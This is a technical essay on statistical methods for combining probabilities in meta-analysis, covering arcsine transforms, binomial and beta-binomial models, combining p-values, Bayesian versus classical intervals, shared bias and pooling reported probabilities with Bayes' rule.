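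Converting a double arcsine average back to a probability requires a single sample size, but the studies in a meta-analysis have different ones. The usual choice was the harmonic mean of the study sizes, which small studies dominate. In the Nepal data, the harmonic mean was 85, and any sample size from 10 to about 120 gives an overall rate of exactly zero, even though every study had a rate above zero. A sample size of 500 gives about 1.1 infections per 1,000, and 10,000 or more gives 1.9 to 2.0.

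One remedy is to base the sample size on the precision of the combined estimate, as *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) and *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) do. This would have avoided the zero in Nepal. But *Domain of Inverse Double Arcsine Transformation* (2018) reports that the back-transformation also behaves erratically near 1, which matters for studies of accuracy, where rates are often high. *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis* (2022) concludes that nobody should use the double arcsine for meta-analysis. That seems right, since the alternatives don't need an invented sample size.

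The ordinary arcsine has no such problem, but the choice of scale still matters. For the five experiments, Q is 24.3 on the arcsine scale and 11.2 on the log-odds scale, and the random-effects averages are 0.28 and 0.37. Most of the difference comes from experiment D, whose rate is 0. D has 16% of the weight on the arcsine scale but only 5% on the log-odds scale, where the correction also makes its rate less extreme. Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected under a single success probability, gives a statistic of 14.4.

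### Binomial mixed models

A binomial mixed model is the binomial-normal model described earlier, fitted by maximum likelihood. The computer searches for the mean μ and standard deviation τ of the log-odds that make the observed counts most probable, without first reducing the experiments to estimates and standard errors.

A count of zero needs no correction, because D's result has an ordinary binomial probability, (1 − p)⁸, for any success probability p.

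The model uses a distribution to describe how the success probabilities vary between experiments. The analysis is still classical rather than Bayesian, because it treats μ and τ as fixed unknowns with no prior. Their confidence intervals come from how quickly the likelihood falls away from its maximum.

The beta-binomial model can be classical in the same way. The maximum-likelihood fit to experiments A to E used earlier for empirical Bayes, with a mean of 0.34 and α + β of about 10, is also a classical estimate. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya describe the extra variation with ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). Variation between experiments multiplies the variance of a count from n trials by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. If α + β is 10, the 60 trials in E give as much information about the group mean as 9.4 independent trials from different experiments, and the 8 trials in D give as much as 4.9.

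*Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* applies a mixed model to seven studies of cold coagulation, a treatment for precancerous changes of the cervix. The largest study had a cure rate of 97%, and another had a rate of 80%. Assuming the same cure rate in every study gave an estimate of 96%. Allowing the rate to vary between studies reduced the largest study's share of the information from 74% to 59% and gave an average rate of 93%.

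Mixed models that use exact binomial probabilities remove errors of approximation, but they can't correct for missing or biased trials. In the magnesium trials, a mixed model with varying effects gave an odds ratio of 0.69, even further from the result of the two large trials than the ordinary random-effects estimate of 0.79.

With few studies, the estimate of τ is uncertain, and standard confidence intervals may be too narrow. *Random-effects meta-analysis via generalized linear mixed models* (2025) proposes a correction for this. One of its examples uses seven studies on whether keeping more than one metre apart reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some groups had no infections, and methods that relied on continuity corrections gave estimates too close to no effect and intervals that were too narrow.

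Schwarzer and colleagues recommend mixed models for single proportions. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions*, suggest both mixed and Bayesian models as alternatives to transformations. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, the main practical drawback of mixed models is that software doesn't report a weight for each study. This drawback is minor, since standard software can now fit the models.

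Comparing two groups requires more care, because a model can ignore which control group belongs to which treated group. *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (2026) compares the standard beta-binomial model with a version that preserves this pairing.

### Cochrane's current advice

The chapter by Deeks and colleagues, which Cochrane updated in November 2026, covers comparisons of two treatments, so only its general advice applies to single-group experiments like A to E. It doesn't recommend either the common-effect or the random-effects model for every case, but says reviewers should never choose between them based on a heterogeneity test. Such tests often miss real variation when studies are few or small. One option is to plan both analyses in advance and present the random-effects result if small studies don't differ systematically from large ones.

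RevMan, Cochrane's software, now uses REML by default for random-effects analyses; until 2024 it offered only the DerSimonian–Laird method. It prompts users to choose the Hartung–Knapp interval when there are at least three studies and the estimate of τ² is above zero. With only two or three studies, reviewers should compare the Hartung–Knapp interval with the standard one. The chapter encourages prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies and no sign that small studies give different results.

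For rare events, however, Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers to avoid all inverse-variance methods, including DerSimonian–Laird. They favour the Peto method when fewer than 1% of people have the event, the groups are similar in size and the effect is not exceptionally large. In other cases they favour the Mantel–Haenszel method without corrections, logistic regression or an exact method. RevMan offers none of these three, so reviewers who follow this advice may need other software.

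### Combining p-values

"Combining probabilities" can also mean combining p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the null hypothesis for each of the five experiments is that the success probability is 0.5, and the alternative is that it is lower. Each experiment's p-value is then the binomial probability, under the null hypothesis, of getting the observed number of successes or fewer.

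| Experiment | Successes/trials | p-value | Mid-p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/10 | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| B | 9/20 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| C | 12/40 | 0.0083 | 0.0058 |
| D | 0/8 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |
| E | 33/60 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Fisher's method adds the natural logarithms of the k p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. The result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if the tests are independent, all the null hypotheses are true, and the p-values can take any value from 0 to 1. For the five experiments, the result is 28.7 on 10 degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value of 0.0014.

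Stouffer's method converts each p-value to the point on a standard normal distribution with that probability above it, then divides the sum of these points by √k:

(1.60 + 0.22 + 2.40 + 2.66 − 0.90)/√5 = 2.67

The combined p-value is 0.0038. Pooling the counts and testing 56 successes in 138 trials gives 0.017. When the counts are pooled, E, which has the most trials and a rate above 0.5, offsets more of the evidence from the other experiments.

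*Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) explains that Fisher's method is more sensitive than Stouffer's to the smallest p-value. If one test gives 0.0001 and four others give 0.5, Fisher's combined p-value is 0.008 and Stouffer's is 0.048. Neither method is better in general. Fisher's suits a search for one strong effect among many tests, while Stouffer's suits weak effects that are present in most of them. Analysts can also give larger studies more weight in Stouffer's method.

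### What discreteness does

Count data can produce only certain p-values. With 8 trials, D's three smallest possible p-values are 0.004, 0.035 and 0.145, so a true null hypothesis gives a p-value below 0.05 only 3.5% of the time. D's average p-value under the null hypothesis is 0.60 rather than 0.50. Combining many such p-values by Fisher's method makes the test too conservative, so it can miss real effects.

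The effect on Stouffer's method can be worse. Suppose we test instead whether the success probabilities are higher than 0.5. D's p-value is 1, because it had no successes and every possible result is at least that high. The corresponding point on the normal distribution is minus infinity, so the combined p-value is 1 whatever happened in the other experiments, even if E had 60 successes in 60 trials. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) calls such results absurd.

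A common remedy is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and so averages exactly 0.5 under the null hypothesis. Using mid-p-values in Fisher's method reduces the combined p-value for the five experiments from 0.0014 to 0.00035, but the test may then reject true null hypotheses too often.

*Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson, 2015) derives limits that prevent this. For A to E, the limit is about 0.005, which is weaker evidence than the ordinary Fisher result because the guarantee weakens the result more than the mid-p-values strengthen it.

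It worked better in their own example, a search for intruders among about 18,000 computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A team testing the network's security had used four of the computers for a simulated attack. Fisher's method with ordinary p-values ranked the busiest of these tied for 8,118th for suspicious activity, while the new method ranked it second. But the new method ranked the other three only 384th, 550th and 1,079th.

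Contador and Wu (2025), in *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values*, replace each term in the sum with its average over the range of continuous p-values that the discrete p-value represents. They then compare the total with a distribution that has the correct variance, which is smaller than the usual variance. This makes the error rate accurate when there are many tests, but it can be inaccurate when there are few.

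### What a combined p-value means

The null hypothesis for the combined test is that all the separate null hypotheses are true. Rejecting it means only that at least one is false. A combined p-value of 0.0014 is therefore evidence that at least one of the five success probabilities is below 0.5, but we can't tell from it which, and E's could still be above 0.5.

Combining p-values also doesn't estimate how large an effect is. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.028 for 60 successes in 100 trials and also for 5,096 in 10,000, although the observed rates are 0.60 and 0.51. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, another chapter of Cochrane's handbook, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) accept combining p-values when studies report little else, or when their outcomes and tests are too different to average. The counts are available for A to E, so there's no good reason to reduce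 them to p-values.

A combined p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It measures how surprising the results would be if that hypothesis were true, and uses no prior. Suppose we give equal prior probability to the hypothesis that all five success probabilities are exactly 0.5 and the hypothesis that they are unrelated, with a flat prior on each. The counts favour the second by about 18 to 1, so the first has a posterior probability of about 0.05. This is nearly 40 times Fisher's combined p-value, though different priors would give a different probability.

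For the same reason, Fisher's and Stouffer's methods can't combine two doctors' probabilities for a diagnosis. A doctor who says 0.7 is giving the probability that the diagnosis is correct, and nothing implies that such probabilities would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the diagnosis were wrong.

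## How Bayesian and classical results compare

For the five experiments, the results depend more on the model than on whether the analysis is Bayesian. The table lists the earlier results and adds two Bayesian random-effects analyses. These use the same log-odds, variances and normal distribution as the classical random-effects analysis. They add only a flat prior for the average log-odds and a half-normal prior (the right half of a normal curve centred on 0) for the heterogeneity τ.

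| Method | Success probabilities | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, pooled counts, flat prior | All equal | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Classical, common-effect | All equal | 0.43 | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| Classical, random-effects, standard interval | Varying | 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.54 |
| Classical, random-effects, Hartung–Knapp | Varying | 0.37 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Bayesian, random-effects, prior for τ with scale 0.5 | Varying | 0.38 | 0.22 to 0.53 |
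| Bayesian, random-effects, prior for τ with scale 1 | Varying | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.56 |

The first two estimates differ because of the log-odds approximation. A classical analysis of the pooled counts gives 56/138, or 0.41, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, which is almost the same as the Bayesian result.

Letting the success probabilities vary lowers the estimate and makes the interval about twice as wide under both approaches. The remaining differences come from how each method handles uncertainty about τ. The data are almost equally probable if τ is 0.4 or 0.8, so the relative weight of these values depends mostly on the prior. The prior with scale 0.5 favours 0.4 by 2.6 to 1. The prior with scale 1 favours it by only 1.3 to 1, which gives a wider interval. The standard classical interval ignores uncertainty about τ and fixes it at 0.6.

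### Few studies and rare events

With many large studies, the data outweigh any reasonable prior and the two approaches agree closely. A flat prior counts as two extra trials, so it moves the estimate for E only from 0.550 to 0.548, but the estimate for D from 0 to 0.10. Large collections of studies are unusual, though. Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, found that 66% of 37,773 meta-analyses of yes/no outcomes from Cochrane's database had five studies or fewer.

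With so few studies, the classical estimate of τ is often zero, which turns a random-effects analysis into a common-effect one. Günhan and colleagues give an example with four studies of drugs that prevent organ rejection in children with liver transplants. Each study had between one and four deaths per group. The maximum likelihood estimate of τ was 0.00, while the Bayesian estimate was 0.30. They think zero is most probably too low, which is reasonable because real variation could easily go undetected with so few deaths. But the Bayesian estimate is close to the median of their prior for τ, 0.34, so the data changed it little. For a second outcome, with only three events in three studies, the Bayesian estimate was 0.33.

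Bayesian and classical estimates of τ can disagree even with many studies if events are rare. Hong, Wang and Rosner (2020), in *Meta-analysis of rare adverse events in randomized clinical trials*, analysed 56 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, 29 of which had no deaths from cardiovascular causes. For these deaths, the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ was 0, while two Bayesian models gave 0.34 and 0.41. Their prior for τ was flat from 0 to 2, with a median of 1, so here the data clearly lowered the estimates.

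Bayesian and classical analyses also handle zero counts differently, because a weak prior can replace a continuity correction. For log odds ratios, Günhan and colleagues recommend a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.82, which gives a 95% chance that the odds ratio is between 1/250 and 250. If a trial's N patients are split evenly among the four cells of its table, its log odds ratio has a variance of 4/(N/4), or 16/N. This equals the prior's variance of about 8 when N is 2, so the prior counts as two patients in the whole analysis. A correction that adds one half to every cell adds two patients to each trial that needs it, or 20 patients across ten such trials.

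### Simulations with a known true effect

Researchers use simulations to compare the methods' accuracy because the true effect is unknown in real data. They choose a true effect, generate thousands of artificial meta-analyses from it and apply each method to them. Bias is the typical difference between the estimate and the true effect, coverage is how often the 95% interval contains the true effect, and power is how often the interval excludes "no effect" when an effect exists. Some methods can fail to converge, meaning the computer finds no usable estimate.

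Günhan and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in each of 39 scenarios, with two, three or five studies and control-group risks between 0.5% and 5%. They fitted the binomial-normal model by maximum likelihood and by two Bayesian methods, one with the weak prior and one with an almost flat prior for the treatment effect. Maximum likelihood was badly biased when the treatment had no effect or reduced the risk, because many trials then had no events. The weak prior gave less bias, shorter intervals and, except for the most extreme protective effect, coverage above 95%. The almost flat prior did worse. Maximum likelihood underestimated τ, while both Bayesian methods slightly overestimated it.

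*Comparing various Bayesian random-effects models for pooling randomized controlled trials* (2024) also found that weakly informative priors for the treatment effect did better than non-informative ones in the same model. But it found low power throughout, and a prior that contains almost no information can't compensate for a lack of events.

Bayesian methods were among both the best and the worst in simulations by Hong and colleagues, which compared nine classical and six Bayesian methods on meta-analyses of 30 trials. A Bayesian model with a separate beta distribution for each treatment was among the best, with little bias and coverage of about 95% or slightly more. Three Bayesian models that estimate the log odds ratio directly had relatively large biases when events were rare, even when the treatment had no effect. Most of the common-effect methods, both Bayesian and classical, had poor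 coverage when risks varied widely between trials.

However, the design helped the beta model because Hong and colleagues drew the treated and control risks in each trial independently. In real trials, the two risks are usually positively correlated because both groups come from the same population.

The beta-binomial model also did well in the comparisons from 2018, 2022 and 2026 described below. Researchers fitted it by maximum likelihood, a classical method, so its success there is not evidence for Bayesian methods.

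In *A comparison of methods for meta-analysis of a small number of studies* (2018), Mathes and Kuss tested methods on simulated meta-analyses with five or fewer studies, using values taken from real meta-analyses. They report that the Mantel–Haenszel and Peto methods did best when all trials had the same effect. When effects varied, the beta-binomial model had the best balance of coverage and power. Most random-effects methods based on inverse-variance weights were unsatisfactory even with 10 to 50 studies.

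Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues (2022) extended this to eleven methods in *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*. They simulated meta-analyses of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 studies, with 10,000 data sets for each number of studies, both with and without a treatment effect. The trials had a median of 102 patients, and the median τ was 0.52. The table shows the typical ratio of the upper to the lower limit of the 95% interval for the odds ratio when there was no treatment effect.

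| Studies | Beta-binomial | Hartung–Knapp | DerSimonian–Laird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 1.4 million | 13 |
| 3 | 12 | 80 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The DerSimonian–Laird intervals were the shortest, but their coverage never exceeded 93.3%. The Mantel–Haenszel and Peto intervals had coverage of at most 82%, because they assume a common effect and the simulated effects varied. Both the beta-binomial and Hartung–Knapp intervals reached 95%, but with two studies the Hartung–Knapp intervals were far too wide to be useful.

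No method with adequate coverage had more than 5% power with two studies. Power was at most 21% with three or four studies and below 40% with ten. Felsch and colleagues therefore recommend no particular method for two studies, and suggest using a common-effect analysis, if appropriate, or describing the results in words. They recommend the beta-binomial model for three or four studies, checked against a method such as Hartung–Knapp, and Hartung–Knapp for five or more.

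Bayesian methods may be useful for combining two studies. *Bayesian Approaches for Confirmatory Trials in Rare Diseases* reports that, in an earlier comparison, standard intervals had poor coverage and Hartung–Knapp intervals were very wide, while Bayesian intervals with priors covering plausible heterogeneity were an acceptable compromise.

Jansen and Holling (2023) tested the Bayesian beta-binomial model in *Rare events meta-analysis using the Bayesian beta-binomial model*. They generated data from two models, varying the treatment effect, heterogeneity, baseline risk and sample size. A weakly informative prior for the treatment effect improved bias, mean squared error and coverage. They favour half-normal or exponential priors for the parameter that controls the variation between studies, but still advise caution when data are extremely sparse.

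Changing the prior doesn't always help. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis* compared priors for heterogeneity in meta-analyses of two, four or six small trials. The priors performed similarly with larger trials and more frequent events, but with a control-group risk of 5% the average estimate was too high under all of them. In the simulations in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), all methods tended instead to underestimate the effect when events were few. The direction of the error evidently depends on the design, so analysts have no simple way to adjust for it.

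Re-analysing real meta-analyses shows how often the choice of method changes the result, but not which method is right. *A re-analysis of about 60,000 sparse data meta-analyses* (Schulz, Kramer and colleagues, 2024) applied several methods to Cochrane's data. Among meta-analyses of two to five trials, 9,404 had a statistically significant result with the DerSimonian–Laird method. Of these, 71% were no longer significant with the beta-binomial model, 25% with a Bayesian binomial-normal model and 17% with a classical mixed model.

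Hartung–Knapp intervals gave far fewer significant results, 3,185 with the Paule–Mandel estimate of τ, but 51% of these were not significant under the beta-binomial model. This is surprising because the beta-binomial model had more power than Hartung–Knapp in the simulations. Part of the explanation may be that these figures count only results that lost significance, not those that gained it. Schulz and colleagues suggest that classical methods often underestimate heterogeneity, but also that the Bayesian intervals may be narrow because of the prior.

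### The randomisation objection

A randomised trial compares people who differ only by chance, so each treated group has its own proper comparison group. The standard beta-binomial model does not use this pairing. It estimates one average risk for all the control groups and another for all the treated groups, and then compares the two.

Adding the groups together across trials can show an effect where none exists. Suppose one trial has a 10% risk in both groups, with 30 events among 300 treated people and 10 among 100 controls. Another has a 40% risk in both groups, with 40 events among 100 treated people and 120 among 300 controls. The treatment has no effect in either trial, but the combined counts are 70 events in 400 treated people (17.5%) and 130 in 400 controls (32.5%). The treatment seems to cut the risk by almost half because most of the treated people were in the low-risk trial.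 Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The rosiglitazone data show a similar pattern. Adding up all 56 trials gives a slightly lower rate of heart attacks with the drug (159 in 19,509 people, or 0.82%) than without it (136 in 16,022, or 0.85%). The Peto and Mantel–Haenszel methods, which compare groups within each trial, found a higher risk with the drug, and their intervals excluded equal risk. A Bayesian model with a single risk for each treatment and flat priors gave nearly the same result as simple addition. Bayesian methods do not avoid this problem if the model ignores which groups came from the same trial. Hong and colleagues nevertheless recommend estimating the risk under each treatment first, if the trials share the same treatment and control.

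Felsch and colleagues tried a beta-binomial model that pairs each treated group with its own controls, but it did badly. When there was an effect, its median bias was above 0.10 on the log odds ratio scale, compared with about 0.02 for the standard version. Its coverage fell below 95% with three or more studies. They saw no strong harm from ignoring the pairing, perhaps because all their simulated trials had groups of about equal size.

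A version of this model did much better in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization and its comparison to the standard beta-binomial* (Mathes, Schulz and Kuss, 2026). The standard model assumes that α + β is the same for the treated and control groups. The new version assumes only that β is the same, and is fitted by conditioning on the total number of people in each trial, which links the trial's two groups. It does not separate the trials completely, because they all share the same β.

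The simulations covered 12 scenarios of 10,000 meta-analyses each, with a median of three or nine studies, control-group risks of 1%, 2% or 5%, and either an effect or none. The new version, which respects randomisation, converged in about 88% to 95% of simulations, and the standard version in about 95%. When there was an effect and a median of three studies, the standard version's coverage was only about 90% at a risk of 1%, while the new version's was 95% or slightly more. With a median of nine studies, the new version's coverage fell to about 91% at a risk of 2%. A random-effects analysis with modified Hartung–Knapp intervals had the most bias and very low power.

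Mathes and colleagues conclude that the version that preserves randomisation may be generally preferable. That is reasonable for rare events in groups of similar size, but it doesn't overturn the poor result from 2022, because the earlier simulations included common events, with a median control-group risk of about 13%, while the new ones only covered risks up to 5%.

Both versions can also give absurd estimates. In one simulated data set of seven trials, most of them tiny and one with 614 patients, the version that ignores randomisation gave a log odds ratio of about 400 trillion. The version that respects randomisation gave −0.29, close to the −0.27 from a standard random-effects analysis. In another data set, with very high estimated heterogeneity, the version that respects randomisation gave an absurdly large estimate. An analyst would notice such results and try another method, but a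 moderate bias from ignoring the pairing is harder to notice. Mathes and colleagues advise against the versions that ignore it if any trial has unequal groups, such as two treated people for every control.

They also applied the methods to 60 studies, with 9,044 patients, that compared the risk of stroke after heart bypass surgery with and without a heart-lung machine. In 35 of the studies, nobody in either group had a stroke. The random-effects analysis excluded those 35 and gave an estimate much closer to no effect than any beta-binomial model did. The beta-binomial model that preserved randomisation gave an estimate slightly closer to no effect than the other two did, with a slightly narrower interval.

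### Credible intervals, confidence intervals and priors

A Bayesian 95% interval, called a credible interval, has a 95% probability of containing the unknown value, given the data, the model and the prior. For D, with no successes in 8 trials and a flat prior, it runs from 0.003 to 0.34. The exact classical interval, from 0 to 0.37, comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true success probability at least 95% of the time, whatever that probability is. Interpreting the classical interval as having a 95% probability of containing D's success probability implicitly assumes a prior.

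A 95% Bayesian interval has 95% coverage on average over the prior distribution, but its coverage at a particular value can be much lower. With a flat prior and 8 trials, for example, the interval would always miss a true success probability of 0.001, because its lower limit is 0.003 even when there are no successes. This is no problem for someone who thinks 0.001 very unlikely, but it makes a flat prior unsuitable for studying a rare side effect.

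If two studies give exactly the same estimate, the classical Hartung–Knapp interval, unmodified, has a width of zero. The procedure may still have good coverage over many meta-analyses, but two small studies don't justify being 95% sure of a single exact value. The modified version avoids this by making the interval at least as wide as the one from an ordinary standard error with the same multiplier.

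Classical statisticians object to priors because they think the result should depend on the evidence and not on the analyst. This objection is strongest for heterogeneity, where the prior can almost entirely determine the result, as it did in the transplant studies. A company that wants a narrow interval could choose a prior that favours small values of τ. Readers who disagree with the prior can't easily work out what they would have concluded from the data alone, unless the analyst also reports results under other priors.

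Bayesians can reply that classical methods make similar assumptions less openly. Treating τ as exactly zero because three small studies agree is a stronger assumption than almost any prior. Continuity corrections add fictitious patients to the data, and the choice between two classical intervals can matter as much as the choice between two priors. Bender, Friede and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for evidence synthesis in the case of very few studies*, consider a common-effect analysis adequate if one can assume that all the studies estimate the same effect, but that assumption is also a judgement from outside the data.

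The simulations favour Bayesian methods for estimating the treatment effect, since weak priors repeatedly improved the results and exclude little except absurd values. With only two to five studies, any useful estimate of heterogeneity depends on outside assumptions, so a stated prior, checked against alternatives, is better than an estimate that is zero by chance.

### Bias that more studies don't remove

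Both approaches can give a narrow interval around the wrong value if the published studies are a biased sample. Suppose that many researchers each run 20 trials with a true success probability of 0.5, but publish only if they get at least 12 successes. The published experiments then have an average success rate of 0.64. Pooling a hundred of them would give an interval from about 0.62 to 0.66, whether Bayesian or classical. A test for heterogeneity would not detect the bias, because the published rates vary less than they would by chance alone.

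Publication bias is one example of an error that the studies share. The physicist E. T. Jaynes illustrated the problem with a fable about the Emperor of China. Suppose each of a billion people can guess the emperor's height to within a metre. If their errors were independent, averaging the guesses would reduce the error by a factor of √1,000,000,000, to about 0.03 millimetres. But most of them have never seen the emperor and know only the same folklore, so their errors are not independent, and averaging would not remove any error in the folklore.

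To describe this, let s be the standard deviation of each study's own error and b the standard deviation of the error that all the studies share. If there are n studies of equal size,

variance of the average = b² + s²/n

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. If s is 0.10 and b is 0.05, the standard error of the average is 0.071 for 4 studies and 0.051 for 100. Ignoring the shared error would give 0.010 for the 100 studies. No number of these studies can match the precision of a single unbiased study with a standard error below 0.05.

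Random-effects models don't solve this, because they assume that the studies' differences from the average cancel out, so a shared error stays in the average. *Do small studies add up?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism of standard meta-analysis with a version of Jaynes's fable about Albert Einstein. A survey asks 100 million Americans to guess Einstein's height, and their average is 5 feet 8.453 inches. Two official documents give about 5 feet 7 and 5 feet 9. If each guess has a standard deviation of 5 inches and each document one of half an inch, the usual weighted average is almost identical to the survey's average, with a calculated standard error of 0.0005 inches.

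The post solves this by adding an unknown bias, the same for every guess, with its own prior. The survey then gives a height of 5 feet 8 with a standard error of about 2 inches, and including the documents reduces the standard error to 0.4 inches. The survey has almost no effect on the final answer, as it should. One reader argued that people who had never met Einstein should get zero weight. The author replied that even a first uninformed guess would be informative to an alien who had no idea how tall humans are, while a million more guesses would add very little.

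A Bayesian analysis can easily include a shared bias, but the prior for that bias has to come from outside the studies. The survey can estimate only the sum of Einstein's height and the bias, and more guesses can't separate them. A classical analyst faces the same limit and can report how large a shared bias would have to be to change the conclusion. In medicine, past cases where a large, careful trial followed many small ones on the same question can help estimate the likely size of the bias.

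## Combining reported probabilities with Bayes' rule

Sometimes there are no counts to combine, only probabilities. Suppose two doctors examine a patient separately, and each reports a probability of 0.8 that the patient has a certain disease. A colleague who hears both reports can use Bayes' rule to work out exactly how probable the disease is, but only if she knows what probability the doctors started from and how their evidence is related.

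### Multiplying the odds and dividing out the prior

Suppose k people start with the same prior odds for a claim. Each then gets some evidence and reports their posterior odds. Since posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, anyone who knows the prior can recover the likelihood ratio for each person's evidence:

likelihood ratio = reported odds / prior odds

If the pieces of evidence are independent given that the claim is true, and also independent given that it is false, the likelihood ratio for all of them together is the product of the separate ones. Multiplying this product by the prior odds gives

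combined odds = (reported odds 1 × … × reported odds k) / (prior odds)^(k − 1)

This is the same correction as for posteriors calculated from counts. *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (Dietrich, 2004) derives the rule for any number of competing hypotheses.

Each doctor's probability of 0.8 is odds of 4, and the product of their odds is 16. If they started from a prior of 0.5, the combined probability is 16/17, or 0.94. If they started from 0.3, dividing by the prior odds of 3/7 gives odds of 37.3, a probability of 0.97. If they started from 0.8, neither has learned anything that bears on the diagnosis, and the combined probability is still 0.8.

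The table shows some of Dietrich's results for two reports.

| Reports | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.25 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.75 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A higher prior leads to a lower answer because the reports stay fixed along each row. A report of 0.75 implies strong evidence for the claim if the prior was 0.1, but evidence against it if the prior was 0.9. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two independent reports of 0.25 combine to 0.1 if the prior was 0.5, but to 0.5 if the prior was 0.1.

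Multiplying the odds without the correction amounts to assuming a prior of 0.5. The result is too low if the real prior is below 0.5 and too high if it is above. The error grows quickly with the number of sources. Ten people who know only that a die is fair will each put the odds of rolling a six at 1 to 5. The product of their odds is 1 to 9.8 million, although none of them has any evidence against a six.

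If people start from different priors, each has to report a prior as well as a posterior. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives each person's likelihood ratio, and whoever combines the reports can multiply these ratios by their own prior odds. A group that wants a joint answer has to agree on a prior first. Dietrich suggests averaging the members' priors with equal weights, because they all rest on shared information. Equal weights seem fair unless some members are known to be better at interpreting that information.

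### Where does a gene start?

Priors can also differ from case to case. In the LessWrong post *A follow-up probability question*, someone is trying to find the correct start sites of bacterial genes. Each gene typically has 1 to 20 candidate sites, and the prior probability for each site is 1 divided by the number of candidates. One clue is that a candidate overlaps the end of the previous gene. A site with this overlap is correct with probability 0.9 in genes with four candidates and 0.95 in genes with two.

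The 0.95 looks like the stronger result, but it comes from weaker evidence:

- with four candidates, the prior odds are 1/3 and the posterior odds are 9, so the likelihood ratio is 27
- with two candidates, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 19, so the likelihood ratio is 19

For a gene with ten candidates, the prior odds are 1/9, so a likelihood ratio of 27 gives posterior odds of 3 and a probability of 0.75. Reusing the 0.9 from the four-candidate genes would be a mistake, because with ten candidates a probability of 0.9 requires a likelihood ratio of 81.

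To get a single likelihood ratio from one pass through the data, the post proposes weighting each correct site by its number of rivals, then dividing the total by the number of incorrect sites. This works if the true likelihood ratio is the same for every gene. If each of the two percentages came from 100 sites, the estimate would be (90 × 3 + 95 × 1)/(10 + 5), or 24.3, and chance could easily produce the gap between 27 and 19.

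Gelman's blog post *A Bayesian wants everybody else to be non-Bayesian* makes a general case for sharing likelihoods, since a meta-analyst who receives other people's posteriors would have to divide out their priors. He compares the meta-analyst to a judge, who wants to hear what the witnesses saw and not what they inferred from it. He concedes that subjective estimates contain no such pure data.

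Even a likelihood ratio depends partly on priors when "the claim is false" covers several possibilities. Suppose a coin is fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and it lands heads once. Someone who thinks the two kinds of trick coin are equally likely gives heads a probability of 0.5 whether or not the coin is fair, so for them the toss is no evidence either way. Someone who thinks a trick coin is four times as likely to be two-headed as two-tailed gives heads a probability of 0.8 if the coin isn't fair, so their likelihood ratio for "fair" is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Reporting a separate likelihood for each possibility avoids this problem.

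### The multiplicative pool

People seldom report their priors. The multiplicative pool, also called upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"), does without them. It multiplies the reported probabilities for each possibility and rescales the products to sum to one. For probabilities p and q of a single claim, the result is

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Upco is the earlier rule with a prior of 0.5. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defend it differently in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. They consider a person who assigns probability p to a claim and then hears that a peer assigns it probability q. She should treat the report as evidence, and upco gives the right answer whenever the report's likelihood ratio equals q/(1 − q).

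For example, suppose the peer rounds to the nearest tenth and, if the claim is true, the chance of each report is proportional to the number reported. The reports 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 then have probabilities 0/55, 1/55, 2/55, ..., 10/55. If the claim is false, these probabilities are in reverse order. A report of 0.8 therefore has probability 8/55 if the claim is true and 2/55 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If the peer is cautious and rarely reports numbers far from 0.5, both probabilities change by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. Upco therefore fits many different beliefs about the peer.

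The combined probability can be more extreme than either report, which Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident in a drug dosage, and an equally qualified colleague independently reports 96% confidence in the same dosage. The colleague's report should make her more confident, even though it is slightly lower than her own. Upco raises her confidence to 99.9%, while any average of the two reports would lower it.

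Synergy becomes less believable with large numbers of people. If jurors are independent and each is right 80% of the time, only the margin of the vote matters, so a unanimous vote of 10 is exactly as strong evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. Easwaran and colleagues accept this result, which follows from the assumptions. But 2,010 such jurors should split roughly 1,600 to 400, so an almost even split would be good reason to doubt that they were 80% reliable.

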